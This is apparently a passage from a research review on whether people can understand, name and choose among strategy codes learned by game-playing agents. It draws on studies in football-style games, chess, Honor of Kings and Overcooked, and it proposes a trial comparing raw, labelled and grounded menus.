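3. **Predict the next move.** A clip stops, and participants say what the team will do next. Half of them know the label and half don't.
4. **Set the code.** Researchers start from the same saved moment under each code and measure whether the named behaviour follows.

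Unless codes are assigned at random, participants might recognise the situations in which a higher-level policy picks a code, rather than the code itself. Testing labels on games that were set aside matters because a label may describe chance features of the clips it came from.

In the prediction step, if 60% of predictions are right without the label and 63% with it, the label adds only three percentage points.

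For the last step, the researchers could define "pressing" beforehand as the nearest defender getting within two metres of the ball within three seconds. They should then compare how often this happens under different codes, since a team may press fairly often whatever its code. Some tests should also include opponents not used when writing the labels.

### A worked example of matching

Suppose a football team has four codes, and participants match four labels to 100 new clips, 25 for each code. They always recognise codes 1 and 2. They can tell that a clip shows code 3 or 4, but they choose the wrong one of the two half the time. On average, their answers look like this:

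| Code in use | "Press" | "Counter-attack" | "Possession" | "Patient build-up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

They get 25 + 25 + 12.5 + 12.5 = 75 clips right, or 75%, while guessing would give 25%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, subtracts what chance would produce:

κ = (0.75 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.67.

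A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect. The overall kappa of 0.67 doesn't show that people recognised two of the four labels every time but couldn't tell "possession" from "patient build-up". Merging those two gives three names, all of which people recognised every time.

Merging wouldn't help if participants recognised each code 75% of the time and spread their errors evenly over the other three. The kappa would still be 0.67, but no pair would be confused more often than any other. The mutual information between answers and codes would be only about 0.8 bits, compared with 1.5 for the answers in the table and a maximum of 2. Researchers should therefore publish the whole table of answers as well as the kappa.

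The merged menu needs a test on fresh clips, because the researchers chose which labels to merge after seeing the answers. With 50 clips of codes 3 and 4, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so people may be able to tell the two apart slightly better than chance. Codes that look the same can still differ in how often they win, in which case the menu could offer one name and use the stronger code.

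### Rebuilding a target

Research on pictures revealed a weakness in matching labels to clips. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied networks that turn a code of five or ten numbers into a picture or a curve. Participants in their test get one slider for each number and have to move the sliders until the picture is close enough to a target. The test could be adapted for games.

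For simple shapes, one version had sliders that each controlled a single property: shape, size, rotation, horizontal position or vertical position. Fifteen online participants completed 75% of the tasks with it. They completed 51% with a network whose code partly separated the properties, and 15% with an autoencoder, a network that had learned its own code and mixed the properties together.

Other participants did a task more like matching clips. They saw a picture or a curve and used examples to guess whether one hidden slider was at a low, medium or high setting. In one version with curves, people were right 81% of the time with the autoencoder and 65% with the network whose sliders had clear meanings, so the task ranked the two in the wrong order. Volunteers who thought aloud said they compared the images by eye, without working out what the slider did. Someone could likewise learn which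 football clips look alike without knowing what a code will do next, so matching can't replace the other steps.

Ten volunteers also typed in names for sliders that controlled images of handwritten digits. One network had learned from labelled digits, and volunteers named its slider for the digit "number", "class" and, twice, "digit". They agreed less about its other sliders. One person called a slider "curve" and another called it "up down bias". Few could name anything in the autoencoder. People therefore agreed most about the part of the code that training had tied to human labels. Asking a handful of people to name each code independently would be an easy first check for games too.

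In the digit tasks, Ross and colleagues reported completion rates of 71% for one network with ten controls that had learned from labels and 35% for the ten-slider autoencoder. The true difference was probably larger, because they left out online participants who didn't complete a single digit task. They kept 88% of participants for the first network but only 42% for the autoencoder. People could also complete some tasks without understanding, by nudging each slider and watching whether the score improved.

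In a game, the target would be a clip, and the participant would look for the code that makes the team play that way. With four codes, someone who understands them needs one attempt, compared with an average of 2.5 for someone who tries them in random order. Feedback would be slower than with pictures, which change as soon as a slider moves, because a counter-attack may take minutes to appear and depends on the opponent. Researchers would also need a sensible measure of how alike two stretches of play are. Even with digits, eight of the ten volunteers said the similarity score didn't match their own impression.

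### Strategies without a word

One of those volunteers understood certain sliders but had trouble naming them, because "there's not an agreed upon word for it". People could also understand a strategy code but have trouble naming it, especially if the policy has found a new strategy.

Existing words can name a surprising amount of what a policy has learned. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from activity in AlphaZero's network, although the program learned without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) examine AlphaZero's patterns that have no existing names and give the full results of the experiment in which four grandmasters studied them.

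Each grandmaster worked on three or four of these patterns, which the researchers call concepts. The grandmasters first tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
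|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, which the researchers report as statistically significant. Counting only how many concepts improved or got worse gives weaker evidence, because a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would occur by chance about one time in nine.

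The grandmasters may also have learned a more general habit of looking for the odd-looking moves that AlphaZero prefers. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but consider it less likely with players who routinely search for such moves. A control group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions would show whether this happened. Schut and colleagues did run this comparison with a weaker version of AlphaZero as the student, which learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions.

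The concepts were also unusually teachable. The researchers discarded 97.6% of their candidates when they tested whether another program could learn them, then 27.1% of the rest for not being new enough. Fewer than 2 in 100 survived, so an ordinary discovered code may be much harder to learn.

The grandmasters never saw a label for any concept. The researchers describe one concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but they warn that such descriptions oversimplify. They admit that it isn't obvious what two example positions for another concept have in common, but they could relate that concept to a familiar idea. A graph of links between concepts connected it to "space", the term for how much of the board a player controls.

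A new name doesn't have to describe the strategy, though. Most beginners don't know what the Italian word "fianchetto" means, and they learn the term from examples. A coach could call code 3 "Tango" if the players had studied enough varied clips of it. The experiment makes this more plausible, but it didn't test whether the grandmasters could tell the concepts apart, which they would need to do to know when a name applies. A player can find AlphaZero's move in a puzzle without noticing which earlier puzzles it resembles.

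Researchers could test this with invented names. One group would study examples sorted by name, and another would study the same examples in random order without names. Both groups would then predict moves in new positions, and the first group would also sort those positions by name. If the first group sorted the positions correctly but predicted moves no better than the second, the names would be useful for talking about the strategies but not for predicting play.

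## What happens when people choose among codes during play?

Somebody who directs teammates in a live match has to choose within seconds, usually while playing too, whereas a grandmaster with a puzzle has time to compare positions. Gao and colleagues tested this in Honor of Kings, where people played in teams with agents that accept commands.

### How the agents handle a command

Each command specifies an event, one of 144 map cells, and a time limit. The limit is always 20 seconds, because players in recorded games completed about 80% of such tasks within that time.

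Three networks then deal with commands:

1. **Proposing.** One network learned from games by the top 1% of players to predict where a player would be in 20 seconds and what they would be doing. The agents use its predictions as their own plans, and can also show them to people as signals on the map.
2. **Carrying out.** Another network started as a copy of WuKong, an agent that easily beats strong human players. Further training gave it extra reward for getting closer to the commanded cell.
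3. **Selecting.** The selector estimates how much reward each available command would bring a given agent, and picks the best one. It gives double weight to rewards earned after the agent arrives.

The extra reward depends only on location, so an agent sent to attack the dragon may instead attack an enemy hero standing next to it.

When Gao and colleagues made the reward for reaching the commanded place large enough, the agents completed nearly all their commands but won far fewer games, partly because some commands led them to their deaths. The researchers settled on a smaller reward, with which the agents completed 82% of commands and still won about half their games against the strongest existing agents.

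### Thirty players and their teammates

The trial had 30 experienced participants, 15 from the top 1% of players ("high-level") and 15 from the top 30% ("general-level"). They played with three kinds of agent without knowing which kind they had. The first kind followed its own plans and neither sent nor received commands. The second picked a command at random, and the third used the selector. The opponents were always five agents of the first kind. The researchers slowed the agents' reactions to match those of strong players.

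The table shows how often each team won. The number of people varied, and agents filled the remaining places in the team of five.

| Agents | One general-level player | One high-level player | Two high-level players | Three high-level players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 23% | 42% | 26% | 8% |
| Random choice of command | 5% | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Selector | 37% | 54% | 39% | 18% |

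If each participant played 20 matches with one person per team, split evenly among the three kinds of agent, each figure in the first two columns comes from about 100 games. The gains of 14 and 12 percentage points would then each have a margin of error of about 13 points. But the selector agents did best in all four columns, which would be unlikely if they were no better than the others.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from people directing agents, because the agents also sent commands to people. General-level participants followed 73% of the selector agents' commands and high-level participants followed 79%, so some of the extra wins may have come from the agents' good advice. In tests without people, selector agents that exchanged commands won 58% of their games against WuKong, compared with 49% for agents that didn't communicate. A trial in which only people could send commands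 would show what human direction adds.

The selector agents followed 61% of commands from general-level players and 73% of those from high-level players. Refusing some commands can help the team because every command goes to all the agents. If four agents answered a call to the dragon, nobody would defend the rest of the map. In one scene with three competing commands, the selector sent two heroes to one place, two to another and one to the third, which matched how high-level players ranked the commands.

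But refusals also limit control, and they are most likely when the person's choice differs from the selector's. Someone with an unusual plan, such as giving up a tower to draw the enemy away, would probably have the least control when a command could matter most. The lower figure for general-level players fits this explanation.

An agent may also accept a command but not complete it. If "followed" means only that the selector chose the command, and if the 82% completion rate also holds for people's commands, the agents would reach the right place for about 50% of a general-level player's commands (0.61 × 0.82) and about 60% of a high-level player's.

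Participants didn't seem to mind, rating the selector agents' responses to their commands at about 4 out of 5 and the agents overall at 4.3 to 4.5. They rated the random agents' responses slightly higher than those of agents that ignored commands, but gave the random agents only 1.2 to 1.3 overall, compared with 2.5 to 2.7 for the agents that ignored commands. Participants apparently preferred teammates that ignored their commands to losing with teammates that followed them at the wrong time.

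### A cooking partner with settings

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, studied whether people value control apart from its effect on the score. They used a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both cooks a point.

The agent's code consists of three weights. Its reward at each step is

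R + ω₁·D + ω₂·O + ω₃·P,

where R is the ordinary reward for deliveries by either cook. D, O and P equal 1 when the agent itself delivers a dish, puts an onion in the pot or fills a dish with soup, and 0 otherwise. The program draws new weights at random for every training episode and gives them to the policy as input. The code is therefore grounded in rewards that people wrote. Participants saw −1 as "Discourage", 0 as "Neutral" and 1 as "Encourage". One setting covered both filling and delivering dishes and another covered onions, which makes nine combinations.

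A first experiment with 59 people tested whether this training produced a good partner when people could not see or change the settings. On four of the five kitchen layouts, people delivered more dishes with this agent, set to neutral, than with an agent trained in the ordinary way, alongside copies of itself.

In the main experiment, 116 people played with three versions of the agent: one whose settings they chose before each round, one whose settings they could see but not change, and one whose settings were hidden. After each round, they rated the agent on 21-point scales. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for the first two versions than for the one with hidden settings, after adjusting for the score and other differences.

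| Version | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible but fixed | +1.8 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Chosen by the participant | +2.1 | +1.6 | +1.4 |

The +0.4 and +0.2 differences are small enough to be due to chance. Seeing the settings therefore accounted for most of the gain in predictability, while choosing them made the partner seem more effective and more enjoyable. McDonald and Gonzalez found no difference in predictability when they compared the two visible versions directly. These results are ratings, though, and nobody had to predict what the agent would do next.

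Participants gave lower ratings when they thought the partner wasn't following its settings. Their ratings of effectiveness and enjoyment fell more when they had chosen the settings themselves. A partner that sometimes refuses may therefore annoy people more if it has a visible control panel than if it has none.

For the last round on each layout, participants could pick any of the three versions, and most picked the one they could control. Although they earned a bonus for every dish, on three of the five layouts they tended to encourage one job and discourage the other when other combinations scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as some evidence that people value predictability over the score. But participants had controlled the agent for only three rounds on each layout, so they could have tried at most three of the nine combinations, and many may not have known which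 one scored best.

### Does a written description help?

"Encourage onions" needs little explanation, but a code for a whole strategy may need more than a name. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) tested a six-page description of an agent. The participant and the agent each fly an aircraft and have four minutes to find out which targets on a map are hostile and what weapons those targets have. An aircraft has to fly within a weapon's range to identify it. The agent's aircraft withstands damage better than the participant's.

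Participants can let the agent set its own priorities, set those priorities themselves, or send the agent to a particular point. The agent follows hand-written rules, so the researchers could describe exactly how it works, which nobody can do for a discovered code.

Twenty people read the description, 20 practised with the agent for one round and 20 did neither. Both informed groups ordered the agent to identify weapons more often than the uninformed group did, a strategy that makes good use of the agent's tougher aircraft. The difference was largest in the first two of the four rounds, and the uninformed group later moved towards the same strategy. The readers also sent the agent to particular points more often than the other groups did, and left it on automatic less often.

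The description changed how people directed the agent, but not how well they did. The average scores were 1,287 for those who read the description, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for the rest. Many readers let the agent take all the risks. This typically earned them a safe score of about 1,300 points, but they missed the bonus for finishing early.

The results for understanding are inconclusive. On a three-question quiz about what the agent would do, the readers averaged 1.85 correct answers, those who had practised 1.84 and the uninformed group 1.50, but these differences could be due to chance. One question asked whether the agent would give priority to an area with six more targets than the others. The agent's rule requires at least seven, so the correct answer was no, but only 45% of the readers got this right. Most participants thought the formulas for the agent's priorities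 were too complicated to use during play.

In interviews, 23 participants valued knowing how the agent chose its targets and its path, and 13 valued knowing what it was better at than they were. A coach can't learn either from a name like "counter-attack." A more useful menu might add that the code works against teams that push far upfield and does badly against cautious ones.

More control can also do harm. Seven participants sent the agent from point to point so often that they neglected their own aircraft. A short list of codes might prevent this by giving people fewer decisions to make.

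Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, showed some participants the policy itself. Fifty people played two Overcooked layouts, with ten people assigned to each kind of partner. Some partners followed a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. One group could edit the tree between rounds, another could only look at it, and a third played with the same tree without seeing it.

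On the layout where the cooks could also work separately, people who edited the tree scored higher than those who only looked at it. Looking at the tree gave no measurable advantage over not seeing it, even though the original trees, once simplified, had only two or three possible endings. Reading a tree may help people only when they can act on what they read.

Another group played with a neural network that they could neither read nor edit. The network did better than all the trees on the layout where the cooks had to cooperate, and about as well as the edited trees on the layout where cooperation was optional. But the network was the stronger player from the start. On the optional layout, it had averaged 295 points with its training partner, compared with 171 for the tree. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would do better with a readable partner than with an unreadable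 one of equal strength.

### Agents that infer the player's strategy

People can also benefit from a code they never see. For example, the cooking agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* infers its partner's type.

Its designers first recorded games between many different agents. A network compressed the recordings into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorted these into types of partner. The designers then trained a single agent to work with all the types, giving it the current partner's type as input.

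When the agent meets a new partner, each type starts with the same weight. The program uses each type to predict the partner's next action, then multiplies the type's weight by p^η, where p is the probability it gave to what the partner really did and η controls the speed of learning. After rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1, it replaces each weight w with

(1 − α)·w + α/K,

where K is the number of types and α is a small number. The agent plays as if its partner belonged to the type with the highest weight.

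Suppose there are two types, η is 1 and α is 0.1. If the partner's action has probability 0.6 under the first type and 0.2 under the second, their weights go from 0.5 each to 0.75 and 0.25, and the last step changes these to 0.725 and 0.275. Without that step, ten such actions would make the first type 3¹⁰ ≈ 59,000 times as likely as the second. If the person then changed strategy, it would take ten actions that favored the second type equally strongly to make the types equally likely again. With the last step, no weight can fall below 0.05, and three of those actions are enough to give the second type the larger weight.

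In a study with 119 people, teams scored higher with this agent than with either of two others trained to work with varied partners. The agent had learned the types without any human data, and nobody had to name them. This works well for someone who wants a helpful partner.

It doesn't let the person choose the agent's strategy, though. Somebody who wants the agent to carry the onions can only stop carrying them and hope that the agent has learned to take over when a partner does this. If the person plays in a way that matches none of the types, the agent responds to the closest one.

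An agent can even use what it infers about a person's strategy against them. In a game of tag in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022), the agent tries to catch a person whose hidden strategy is where on a circle they hide and how they move in response to the agent.

### People who used discovered codes

Rho and colleagues' work with simulated robots comes closest to a trial of discovered codes. Five people, two of whom co-wrote the paper, used a keyboard to choose among skills that the robots had learned in sumo and boxing. They steered a four-legged robot through a maze, made it push a cube to a target and steered a humanoid through another maze. The robots' training had included no walls or cubes. Each person attempted each task five times, and at least 84% of the attempts at each task succeeded.

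This shows that people can select discovered codes and get useful results, at least for movement. However, the participants first read tips on the controls and practised for up to five minutes. The tips may have worked like post-hoc labels, so the trial doesn't show what people could do with unexplained numbers. Mistakes are also easy to correct in a maze, because a player who turns the wrong way sees it at once and can press another key. A football coach who picks the wrong plan may not find out until the other side has scored.

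Fights may be harder for people. Four people played 20 sumo games in total against the trained agent and won two. If they used the same five skills as the agent, the agent must have been much better at choosing among them.

Two studies of robot arms, controlled by a joystick whose directions produced learned movements, suggest that practice can partly make up for the lack of names. In *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots* (2021), one of two disabled users was unsure at first what the directions meant, but found them intuitive after a minute or two. Both users did better than with their usual controls. In *Learning Latent Actions without Human Demonstrations* (2021), the arm occasionally did things that participants didn't want, which the researchers believe confused people and contributed to their mixed opinions of the method.

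No published trial appears to have let people choose among discovered codes for team tactics during play, or to have compared such codes with grounded ones. When one player in the three-against-three ball game kept a fixed code, the researchers chose that code and no person was playing. McDonald and Gonzalez wrote their own rewards because they thought discovered skills might not match what people expect, but they didn't test this.

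### The missing comparison

The comparison needs one game and three menus.

| Menu | What the player sees | Where the code comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | "1", "2", "3", "4" | Training for distinct behaviour |
| Labelled | "Press", "Counter-attack" and so on | The same network as the raw menu |
| Grounded | "Press", "Counter-attack" and so on | A network trained with human labels or written rewards for these strategies |

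The raw and labelled menus control the same network, so any difference between them comes from the words. The labels should already have passed a matching test with new clips, and the people who wrote them shouldn't take part in the trial. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (2021) used a similar design for a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*. One group received descriptions of what the agent could do, and another received its basic actions. Both groups then planned how to get from one picture of the game to another.

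The grounded menu needs a separate network, which could play worse or better than the other one. In the ball game, the team with written rewards was stronger. Researchers could save many versions of each network during training and choose one of each, so that the two win equally often against the same opponents when a program picks the codes at random. Otherwise, as in the study by Paleja and colleagues, a difference in playing strength could look like an effect of readability. The agents should also have no selector that can refuse a choice, because with one, a failure could mean either that the person chose badly or that the agent didn't follow the choice.

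Researchers would score each menu in three ways:

- **Prediction.** After picking a code, the player says what the team will do next.
- **Selection.** The player receives a goal, such as winning the ball near the opponents' end, and picks a code. The researchers measure whether the team does this within a set time, and how often it does so under the other codes.
- **Result.** The researchers count wins.

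A player can do well on one of these scores and badly on another. Someone can win games with a code whose behaviour they can't predict, as with the chess players chosen by their records, and someone else may lose even though the code does exactly what they want.

If people predicted and selected codes as well with the labelled menu as with the grounded one, naming codes after training would be enough, at least in that game. A clear advantage for the grounded menu would justify the extra human effort during training. People using the raw menu might also catch up with practice, as the uninformed group did in the study by Bowers and colleagues. Names would then mainly save time. The researchers should therefore report early and late matches separately.

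Suppose players make a successful selection 60% of the time with one menu and 70% of the time with another. A trial needs about 350 attempts per menu to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If each player makes ten attempts, that is 35 players per menu, or 105 for three menus. The real number would be somewhat higher because one player's attempts tend to resemble each other, but the cooking study recruited 116 people online.
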